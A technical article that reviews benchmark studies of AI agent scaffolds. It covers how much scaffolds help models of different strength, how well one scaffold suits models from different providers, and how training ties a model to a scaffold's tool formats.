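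On BigToM, the two models started level and gained about the same amount. On the other three benchmarks, Gemini-3.5-flash started at 0.75 or higher and gained almost nothing on average. This suggests that the gain depends more on how much room a model has to improve than on which model it is. BigToM is a special case, though, because code can answer most of its questions without the model.

Headroom and gain had a correlation of 0.75 across all combinations of builder, benchmark and target model. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a low starting score raises both headroom (1 minus the starting score) and gain (the final score minus the starting score). If scaffolds brought every model to exactly 0.85 on every benchmark, the correlation would be 1. A scaffold that people had designed for these questions brought GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash to nearly the same score, 0.939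 and 0.941.

Scaffolds can also do harm. Gemini-3.5-flash got worse in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, and every builder lowered its score on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.4-mini never got worse. A simple formula shows why a strong model is at more risk:

gain = *f* × (1 − *s*) − *b* × *s*

Here *s* is the success rate without the scaffold, *f* is the share of failures that the scaffold fixes, and *b* is the share of successes that it spoils. As *s* rises, the scaffold has fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil. On average, the eight strongest scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini fixed 83% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7% of its right ones. At those rates, the gain falls to zero when *s* is 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.07), or about 0.92, and a model with a higher success rate would do worse with the scaffold than without it.

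Gemini-3.5-flash started above that point on MuMA-ToM, at 0.98. But it started at only 0.82 on Hi-ToM, and scaffolds still made it worse. They must have fixed fewer of its failures, or spoiled more of its successes, than those rates imply. The questions a strong model still gets wrong may be the hardest for a scaffold to fix. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring headroom for each kind of question and using no scaffold where the model already does well.

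The comparison covers only two target models, from different companies, so other differences between them could have contributed.

### Ten models in seven scaffolds

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested more models but measured how much scores varied between scaffolds, with no direct-prompting baseline. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office, research and software tasks, once per combination. Each task has several weighted parts, such as an updated register or a consistent report. The score is the total weight of the parts that pass, or zero if the agent breaks a safety rule.

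The table shows each model's average score over the seven scaffolds, the standard deviation of its seven scores, and the gap between its highest and lowest rates of full credit.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation | Full-credit gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
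| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.0 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | 14.6 | 16.1 |

Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. The rank correlation between a model's average score and the standard deviation of its scores across scaffolds was −0.76. The correlation was similar (−0.73) for variation in how often a model scored at least 0.80 on a task, but close to zero (+0.16) for variation in how often it earned full credit.

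The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Qwen3.8-27B scored between 58 and 65 in five scaffolds but only 34 in Nanobot and 26 in Goose, where it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Those two low scores both lower its average and raise its standard deviation, making the model look weak and sensitive to the scaffold. In OpenCode it scored 65.1, within 2 points of GPT-5.6 Luna. Without Qwen, the correlation is −0.67. Without Gemma as well, it is −0.52 (calculated from the table), which could easily be due to chance with only eight models. Those eight models are also within 5 points of one another, which leaves little difference in strength to study.

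The full-credit result is no more reliable. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, either Codex or OpenCode, but not both, earned full credit on 56 of the 274 tasks. By a rough calculation, if seven equally good scaffolds differed at that rate, the best and worst would typically be about 5 points apart by chance alone. Several of the gaps in the table are about that size.

A model's average score is also a poor predictor of how often it earns full credit. Averaged over scaffolds, each of the ten models earned full credit on between 23% and 29% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest rate despite having the third-highest average score. Every model therefore had more than 70 percentage points of room to improve on this measure. If the effect of scaffolds depends on room to improve, there is no reason to expect models with higher average scores to be less sensitive to scaffolds.

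### The GAIA study

The main evidence against the idea comes from a study designed to test it. In May 2026, Starace publicly registered a set of predictions before collecting any data. One was that performance would vary less between scaffolds for three leading models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) than for two mid-range ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5).

Each model attempted questions from GAIA, the benchmark of assistant-style tasks, three times in each of three scaffolds:

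- ReAct, the usual agent loop
- planner-actor-rater, in which the model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and then judges the answer and can send it back for more work
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes one plan without using tools, and a fresh call carries it out

There were 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 at Level 2, which is harder. A program checked the answers.

A software defect spoiled 314 of the 6,255 planned attempts when Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its programming library couldn't read. All of them used a Claude model in one of the two planning scaffolds, so the defect made those scaffolds look worse than they were. Starace therefore analysed the data both with these attempts counted as failures and without them. The table excludes the spoiled attempts. It gives Level 2 accuracy in per cent, then the gap between the best and worst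 scaffold in percentage points.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Level 2 gap | Level 2 gap, spoiled attempts as failures | Level 1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 9.7 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
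| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

With the spoiled attempts left out, all three leading models had smaller gaps at Level 1 than both mid-range models, as predicted. The prediction failed at Level 2, where Opus 4.7, one of the leading models, had the largest gap. GPT-5.5 had the smallest, and none of the differences between its scaffolds was large enough to rule out chance.

Starace then tested whether scaffolds affect some models more than others, using this equation for the probability *p* of a correct answer:

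ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = scaffold + model + pairing of scaffold and model + level + question

The pairing term improved the fit far more than chance would if scaffolds helped every model equally on this scale (p < 0.0001). This held with or without the spoiled attempts.

That result shows that the effect differs between models, but not that it is larger for stronger models. With the spoiled attempts excluded, planner-actor-rater multiplied Opus 4.7's fitted odds of success by about 3.3 compared with ReAct, and GPT-5.5's by about 1.2. Planner-then-executor multiplied Opus 4.7's odds by 3.6 and Haiku 4.5's by 0.4, so Haiku did worse with it. With the spoiled attempts counted as failures, Opus 4.7's figures drop to 1.5 and 1.1, and the largest effect is Gemini's, at 3.0 with planner-then-executor. Whether Opus 4.7 stands out therefore depends on how the analysis treats the spoiled attempts.

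Counting the spoiled attempts as failures penalizes the scaffold for a fault in Anthropic's software, but leaving them out probably makes the planning scaffolds look too good. The error tended to appear in long runs, which are often the hard ones, after the evaluation software had removed older web addresses from the context. The true Level 2 gap for Opus 4.7 is probably between 14 and 28 points.

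A more serious problem is that the scaffolds didn't all have the same tools. The two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. The ReAct scaffold had neither, and the model had to navigate a web browser page by page instead. Opus 4.7's low score with ReAct could be due to trouble with that browser as much as to the lack of a plan.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they can be compared fairly. At Level 2, excluding the spoiled attempts, their scores differed by 26.2 points for Haiku 4.5, 10.9 for Gemini, 4.3 for GPT-5.5, 3.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3 for Opus 4.7. Only the differences for Haiku and Gemini are clearly larger than chance would explain. Among the Claude models, the weakest was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold and the strongest the least, as Starace had predicted. The comparison can't show how much a plan adds to a plain loop, but it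 makes the 28-point gap poor evidence that stronger models depend more on a scaffold's structure.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs, although the registered plan was to turn it on. A model that reasons before acting already does some planning, so a separate planning step might add less. The strong models may therefore have gained more in this experiment than they would in normal use.

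Starace offers two explanations for the Level 2 result. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability on harder tasks. Or strong models may have scored too close to the maximum at Level 1 for a large gap to appear there. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Headroom only sets an upper limit on how much a scaffold can help. Haiku 4.5 had the most room to improve at Level 2, and planner-actor-rater raised its accuracy by 19 points, but planner-then-executor lowered it by 7. A scaffold that relies on the model's own plan helps little if the plan is bad. Similarly, in 2022, smaller PaLM models did worse with the ReAct loop than with simpler prompts. Gains may therefore be largest for models of intermediate strength, which can use the help and still have failures to fix.

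### Points or share of failures

The same results can support either answer, depending on the scale. TaskGround, the household-robot pipeline, is a good example because Li and colleagues tested eight models of very different strength on the same tasks. The next table uses their published success rates on goal tasks to calculate the share of each model's failures that the scaffold removed:

share of failures removed = (success with scaffold − success without) ÷ (100 − success without)

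| Model | VirtualHome, direct prompting (%) | Points gained | Failures removed | Failures removed, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 51% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5 | 34.5 | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 50% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 41.0 | 45% | 30% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 5.0 | 38.5 | 41% | 36% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.5 | 48.0 | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 47.5 | 48% | 42% |
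| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 | 37.0 | 37% | 29% |

In VirtualHome, GPT-5 gained 28.0 points, the fewest of any model, while Qwen3.5-9B gained 47.5. GPT-5 could have gained at most 54.5 points, so it achieved 51% of its possible gain, the largest share of any model.

GPT-5's lead is too small to mean much. Its failures fell from 109 to 53, or 51%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 172 to 86, or 50%. On BEHAVIOR's 65 goal tasks, the scaffold removed 34% of GPT-5's failures and 48% of GPT-4.1's. The more reliable finding is that in VirtualHome the scaffold removed between 37% and 51% of failures for every model, with no sign that the share falls as models get stronger.

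On the theory-of-mind benchmarks, the scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score by more than twice as many points as Gemini-3.5-flash's, but they removed similar shares of the two models' failures (51% for GPT and 46% for Gemini, again calculated from the published averages). These averages hide differences between benchmarks, since nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM.

If a scaffold always removes half of a model's failures, a model with a 10% success rate gains 45 percentage points and a model with a 90% success rate gains 5. The gain in points shrinks as models improve, even though the scaffold fixes the same share of failures.

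TaskGround multiplied GPT-5's odds of success on the VirtualHome goal tasks by about 3.3 and GPT-4.1's by about 8.1, so GPT-5 again gains less when gains are measured in odds. The choice of measure matters for the GAIA study because Starace's equation measures effects in odds. If a scaffold removes the same share of failures from two models with different baseline success rates, it multiplies their odds by different amounts, so the pairing term can still be significant.

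Percentage points are useful for counting how many extra tasks get done. On 1,000 requests like those in VirtualHome, TaskGround would complete about 475 more with Qwen3.5-9B and 280 more with GPT-5. The share of failures removed is more useful for judging reliability. A rise from 95% to 97.5% is only 2.5 points, but it halves the failures, so a robot would average 40 tasks per failure instead of 20.

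### From one generation to the next

If headroom limits what a scaffold can add, scaffolds should matter less on any fixed benchmark as models improve. A survey by Guo and colleagues collects published results on SWE-bench Verified that seem to show this. The table gives each model's lowest and highest success rates across scaffolds, in per cent, excluding scores that the models' makers reported.

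| Model | Lowest | Highest | Spread (points) | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 38.8 | 15.6 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6 | 53.6 | 20.0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2 | 77.6 | 4.4 | 3 |

The bottom row mixes two models. Its 73.2% is from Opus 4 in SWE-agent, an agent loop for software repair, and its 77.6% is from Opus 4.5 in OpenHands. We can roughly separate the models using other figures in the survey. Opus 4 scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, a spread of 5.6 points. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking and 74.4% with medium reasoning, a spread of 0.8 or 3.2 points depending on the setting. Both models' spreads are still small, but each comes from only two scaffolds, and the range tends to be smaller when fewer scaffolds are compared.

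The 20-point spread for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has problems too. The lowest score, 33.6%, comes from a June 2024 run of SWE-agent, while the other five scaffolds scored between 49.0% and 53.6%, a range of 4.6 points. This row may also mix two models, because Anthropic updated the model in October 2024 and the later runs used the new version where the version is known. Much of the apparent narrowing since 2024 therefore comes from that one early run. Better scaffolds probably account for some of it too, since developers had copied one another's good ideas by 2025.

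Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, shows no such narrowing. On its public leaderboard, GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% to 49.6% depending on the scaffold. Three stronger models varied by similar amounts or more:

- GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 78.4%
- Claude Opus 4.6, from 58.0% to 76.4%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 59.4% to 80.2%

Among the 20 models with at least three scaffolds on the leaderboard, the median spread across scaffolds was 13.6 points. Each entry ran every task five times, so chance can't explain most of these gaps. But the leaderboard isn't a controlled experiment. Teams have often tuned their scaffolds for this benchmark, and entries can differ in prompts, versions and budgets. Someone using an ordinary scaffold on other work might see a smaller difference, as Liu and Han did when they compared three coding products under the same conditions.

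Scaffolds have less room to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified than on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 77% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed about 40% of Terminal-Bench in their worst scaffolds. Scaffolds can't have large effects on a benchmark that models have nearly solved, so the narrowing on SWE-bench is weak evidence that stronger models need less help on tasks that are still difficult for them.

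### Will scaffolds become unnecessary?

Models are already learning to do some of what scaffolds do. Developers now train them in interactive environments where they practise planning, using tools and recovering from errors. Guo and colleagues expect models to gradually take over part of the work that scaffolds do now. The success of mini-SWE-agent supports that view, because it leaves planning and recovery almost entirely to the model. So does the coding study by Fan and colleagues, in which a running task list greatly helped the smallest model on software repairs but not the three larger ones. On this view, better models won't need planning prompts or reminders to finish.

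There is also a theoretical argument that some scaffolds will remain useful. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model may be able to carry out every step of a scaffold and still be unable to represent the whole computation. The scaffold stores the results between calls, so the combined process can do more than the model alone. The paper tests this with models trained from scratch on checking that nested brackets match and on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes through a maze.

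If the argument is right, better training of the same model won't always make the scaffold redundant. But we can't infer where the limit lies for a large commercial model from results on small puzzle models. Commercial models can also reason at length within a single call, so they can do some of what a loop does without one. The same paper cites work that trains models to backtrack by themselves, without a scaffold.

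Other parts of a scaffold run commands, store files and enforce permissions, which training cannot take over because these jobs have to be done outside the model. Guo and colleagues expect scaffolds to keep doing these jobs, and also to supply the environments and records that developers use to train the next models. Training can then change which scaffold works best, so models and scaffolds would develop together.

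People also give stronger models harder work, where scaffolds can still help. Opus 4.7 had little left to gain from a change of scaffold on GAIA's Level 1 questions, but at Level 2 its accuracy still varied by at least 14 points between scaffolds. A developer who removes a planning step because a new model doesn't need it for current tasks may have to put it back when the tasks get longer. The fare limit in the flight-booking example would be useful even if the model never made a mistake, because the person paying would still want a limit that the model can't override.

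## Does one scaffold suit models from different providers?

A scaffold can be compatible with any model without suiting every model. Compatibility requires it to send prompts in a format the provider's service can read and to recognise the tool calls that come back. The scaffold suits a model only if its tools, error messages and stopping rules also fit the way that model tends to work.

In *EvoX*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran six scaffolds with six models on 132 tasks. OpenAI's Codex had the highest success rate with GPT-6 Astra, also an OpenAI model, at 80.2%, but the lowest over all six models together, at 49.6%. The EvoX scaffold had the highest overall score (56.2%), but the researchers work for the company that makes it, so that result needs more caution than the one about Codex.

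Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, measured how well one scaffold serves several models. They ran four scaffolds four times on every task, and compared them using three models and six benchmarks. For each combination, *J* is the average score, with runs that crashed or left nothing to grade counted as zero. They then calculated:

fit = average over the benchmarks of (*J* in this scaffold ÷ *J* in the model's best scaffold)

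cross-model fit = ∛(fit for model 1 × fit for model 2 × fit for model 3)

Fit is scored from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the model did no better in any of the other three scaffolds.

| Scaffold | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K2.7 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Cross-model fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 86.9 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.5 |
| Pi | 73.7 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 77.1 |
| Codex | 72.4 | 60.5 | 91.2 | 73.6 |
| DeepAgents | 60.6 | 61.3 | 71.3 | 64.2 |

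Of the four scaffolds, Codex was the best for Qwen and the worst for Kimi, but Kimi's disadvantage in Codex depended on the task. Kimi solved 10.6% of 45 software repair tasks in Codex and 48.9% in OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long inputs, it solved 54.0% in Codex and 27.7% in OpenCode.

### Five models in four scaffolds

The broadest test of strong models from different companies is *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), by Li, Zhou and colleagues. They paired five models with four scaffolds that accept all of them: OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek Harness (DeepSeek's coding scaffold) and openJiuwen (an open-source framework for building agents). They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. Across three benchmarks, this gave 66 configurations and 6,204 scored runs.

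TUA-Bench has 120 general tasks done through a terminal, ALE-CLI has 99 professional tasks, and the tested part of Terminal-Bench 4 has 63 hard command-line tasks. The table gives average scores in per cent. TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI allow partial credit.

| Benchmark and model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TUA-Bench** | | | | | |
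| Claude Opus 5 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 56.2 | 53.6 | 63.0 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 64.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.5 | 51.9 | 57.6 | 62.6 | – |
| **ALE-CLI** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.1 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.9 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 56.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 48.3 | – |
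| Kimi K3 | 39.2 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 54.9 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.2 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 50.8 | – |
| **Terminal-Bench 4** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude leads GPT by 7.94 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30.16 points in Pi, so comparing the two models in only one of these scaffolds would reveal little about how they compare in the other. Averaged over the five models, though, the four scaffolds scored between 27.9% and 34.6%. Most of the variation comes from particular pairings of model and scaffold, which these averages hide.

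The same scaffold can also be good value for one model and poor value for another. GPT cost $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task in Pi and had its highest score there. Claude cost $20.28 per task in Pi, the most of any of its five scaffolds, and had its lowest score. GPT cost $19.94 per task in DeepSeek Harness, where it made 11,879 calls over the 63 tasks, compared with 2,560 in Pi, and solved five fewer tasks.

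Li, Zhou and colleagues counted one run per task and didn't measure chance variation, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance. A rerun could reverse Claude's lead over GPT in OpenHands (36 tasks to 31), but GPT's lead in Pi (38 to 19) is far too large for that. It is therefore safe to conclude that Pi suits GPT much better than it suits Claude on these tasks, but not that Claude is the better model in OpenHands. In software repair, Liu and Han found smaller differences between scaffolds, most of them under 5 points.

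For four of the five models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another. The exception, Kimi K3, did best in openJiuwen on all three, by 5.6, 6.9 and 11.1 points over its next-best scaffold. Across the three benchmarks, openJiuwen did better than the next-best scaffold on 55 tasks, worse on 27 and equally well on 200. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 300 comparisons. Li, Zhou and colleagues singled out Kimi because it had a steady winner, which makes the result somewhat less surprising, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. On ALE-CLI, openJiuwen led Pi by 24.8 points on life-science tasks but trailed it by 2.3 on computing and mathematics.

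The comparison also wasn't quite even. openJiuwen is a framework, not a finished product, so the researchers assembled a coding agent from its parts. On TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench, they added a component that reports the remaining time before every model call, which could have helped any model that tends to run out of time. They didn't add it to the finished scaffolds.

### Why the same scaffold helps one model and hurts another

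To find out why fit varies, the researchers read pairs of runs in which one model attempted the same task in two scaffolds. In ten pairs, they found 192 moments where something went wrong and the model could have reacted. In 180 of these moments, the model began responding without prompting from the scaffold. Models thus made most repairs themselves, but only if the scaffold gave them an error message.

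Pi's command shell has no default time limit. If a command never finishes, the model receives nothing and the run sits idle until the benchmark's deadline. This happened in 34 Pi runs on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench. In one, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. It started the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked the command to quit, so GIMP waited for more input and the run timed out after 40 minutes. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, whose shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model worked out that the script never quit, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes. This recovery was partly luck, because the stalled command had already saved the image.

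GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limit on 56% to 67% of its shell commands in Pi, so the lack of a default limit is a much smaller problem for it than for a model that rarely sets its own.

A rule in OpenHands has a similarly uneven effect. It ends a run after the model repeats the same failing action several times, which saves money when the model is stuck. It ended 55 runs, 48 of them Kimi's, and only one of the 55 earned any credit. Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi designed a fix to a payments program, then sent the faulty command four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing a file.

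Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a reply that reaches the output limit, the provider's maximum length for one response. Pi ends the run, and OpenHands lets it continue. openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to carry on. It did this in 100 runs, 48 of which went on to earn some credit. The difference matters most for models that reason at length before they act.

These mechanisms explain only some of the differences in the table. Lost connections to the provider interrupted 25 of Kimi's 62 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench, and the researchers scored these as failures because a sturdier scaffold could have resumed. These failures are evidence of how well Pi handles an unreliable service, but little evidence of whether it suits the way Kimi works. The hung commands also don't clearly explain Claude's 17-task drop in Pi.

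### Is a company's own scaffold the best one for its model?

The evidence that models generally perform better in a native scaffold is weaker than one might expect, given that the company has the advantage of being able to design the scaffold and train the model together.

In the study by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored highest with Claude Code on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, but on Terminal-Bench it scored 7.9 points lower with Claude Code than with OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra never scored highest with Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest with its native scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, on two benchmarks and highest with it on Terminal-Bench, by a single task. Native scaffolds therefore came first in three of nine cases, when about two would be expected by chance.

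In the EvoX comparison, by contrast, the same Claude and GPT models each did best in their own company's scaffold. But GPT scored only 1.7 points higher in Codex than in EvoX, a difference of about two tasks.

An older result suggests a much larger benefit. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, tested six models on ten long scenarios, such as building a board game in stages. Each model worked in the researchers' own scaffold and in development kits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The scores are in per cent:

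| Model | Researchers' scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude gained 20.5 percentage points in Anthropic's kit, a relative gain of about 40%, though the paper reports it as "20.5%". GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit, so the evidence for a "home-field advantage" comes almost entirely from Claude. Ten scenarios is also a small sample, and the tasks within a scenario build on one another, so one early mistake can lower several scores. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2 also did better in Anthropic's kit. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trained to work with the kit, or that its structured prompts suit them.

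The best-controlled comparison gives smaller figures. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in their native scaffolds and in one shared ReAct loop built with Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool. The 570 tasks required an agent to check the facts before doing something with consequences, such as confirming that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. Each model attempted every task three times in each scaffold.

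| Model | Native scaffold | Success, native (%) | Success, shared loop (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.6 | 58.4 | +4.2 (−0.7 to +9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 60.7 | 56.0 | +4.7 (0.0 to +9.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 57.9 | 53.5 | +4.4 (+1.1 to +7.9) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen Code | 62.1 | 59.3 | +2.8 (−1.2 to +6.8) |
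| GLM-5.2 | ZCode | 28.6 | 35.4 | −6.8 (−11.2 to −2.5) |

Four of the five models did somewhat better in their native scaffold, though only DeepSeek's gain clearly exceeds chance. GLM-5.2 did clearly worse in ZCode, its maker's scaffold, where it completed the required checks on 29.8% of tasks instead of 38.8%. A native scaffold is a reasonable first choice, but its likely benefit of 3 to 5 points is small enough that a well-matched outside scaffold could exceed it. The GAIA study also found that the choice of scaffold mattered more for some providers than for others.

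### How training ties a model to a scaffold

Companies usually train a model to act as an agent by having it practise in a scaffold or learn from records of successful runs in one. Along with skills such as repairing software or searching for facts, the model learns the scaffold's tool names, argument order and call format. If it uses these in another scaffold, it can produce calls that the new scaffold's code can't read.

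*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One version of the game renames the tools, so that "Go" becomes "NavigateTo" and its argument "receptacle" becomes "destination". Another also merges 13 tools into 5. A model that writes the old command gets the reply "Invalid tool format", even though its intention is clear. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that agents trained in a minimal scaffold got much worse when the tools changed.

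Larger coding models show the same problem. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested models that other teams had fine-tuned for software repair, using scaffolds the models hadn't been trained in. The table gives success rates (%) on SWE-bench Verified for two of these models, both trained on OpenHands runs, and for their base models.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
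|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B (fine-tuned) | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B (fine-tuned) | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |

The Nebius model scored 49.7% in OpenHands but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. The first figure comes from earlier published results and the second from the researchers' own run, so differences in set-up may explain a little of the gap. Fine-tuning helped in all four scaffolds, but it added 24.5 points in OpenHands and only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent.

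Fine-tuning explains only part of the gap. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that it is the cause because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. But even without fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B solved 72% fewer tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, a larger proportional drop than the Nebius model's 59%. Some of the loss therefore comes from mini-SWE-agent being harder for models of this size.

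SWE-Lego's result in OpenCode is much stronger evidence. The fine-tuned model solved 8.4% of tasks there, less than half its base model's share, because it wrote tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't parse. Most of its runs contained no action that OpenCode could execute.

The researchers suspect that planning habits matter more than formats, since scaffolds differ in when a model is supposed to stop exploring and start editing. To test this, they fine-tuned another Qwen model on records of 576 tasks solved in Claude Code, including the plans. Without a separate planning step at test time, its success rate rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, so only part of the benefit carried over to other scaffolds. Because tool formats changed along with planning habits, the experiment can't show which of them limits a model's performance.

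Training can improve a model's score more in an unfamiliar scaffold than in its own. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a training system called Polar, which raised one model's score by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the model's own scaffold. One likely reason is that the model could already use Qwen Code well.

### Adapting the scaffold to the model

When a model doesn't adapt to a scaffold, developers can change the scaffold instead. The simplest way is to keep a separate prompt and set of tools for each model. For example, they could give Kimi separate tools for writing and editing, and GPT little more than a shell.

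Software can partly adapt a scaffold to a particular model. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes PA-Tool, which renames tools with names the model is likely to know from its training, without changing the model's weights. For instance, it renamed "Figlet" to "ascii_converter". The renaming improved the models' performance. Three software developers who reviewed 199 renamed tools also found the new names clearer on average, so some of these changes would help any model, because the original names were obscure.

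Other adaptations repair the model's output. EvoX's code corrects tool calls that a model has written as ordinary text or with badly formatted arguments, if the intended call is clear. Otherwise, it rejects the call or returns it to the model. Similar repairs might have rescued many of SWE-Lego's runs in OpenCode.

A compatibility layer translates messages between a scaffold and a model's provider. One such layer, DCAS, let researchers run Qwen models inside an unmodified copy of Claude Code. But translation isn't always enough. When they tried Codex, which uses a different message format, designed by OpenAI, every call reported success, yet Codex froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no repairs. Token limits can also conflict. Two models trained to handle 32,768 tokens failed in Claude Code, which had a fixed output limit of 32,000, until the researchers extended the models' context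 windows. The 66-configuration study also had to change a default in OpenHands that would have cut off replies at 16,000 tokens for models reached through an outside service.

### Moving search out of the model

Some tools belong to the provider and disappear when the user changes models. Many providers offer built-in web search, for example, running the search themselves and adding the results to the model's context. A scaffold that relies on it is tied to the search engine, price and result format that come with each model.

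*Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes Decoupled Search Grounding, a replacement used at DoorDash, a delivery company. The model requests a search through an ordinary tool call. A gateway checks whether it has a stored answer to the same or a very similar query, and if not, sends the query to an outside search company. The gateway then returns the results in the same format for every model.

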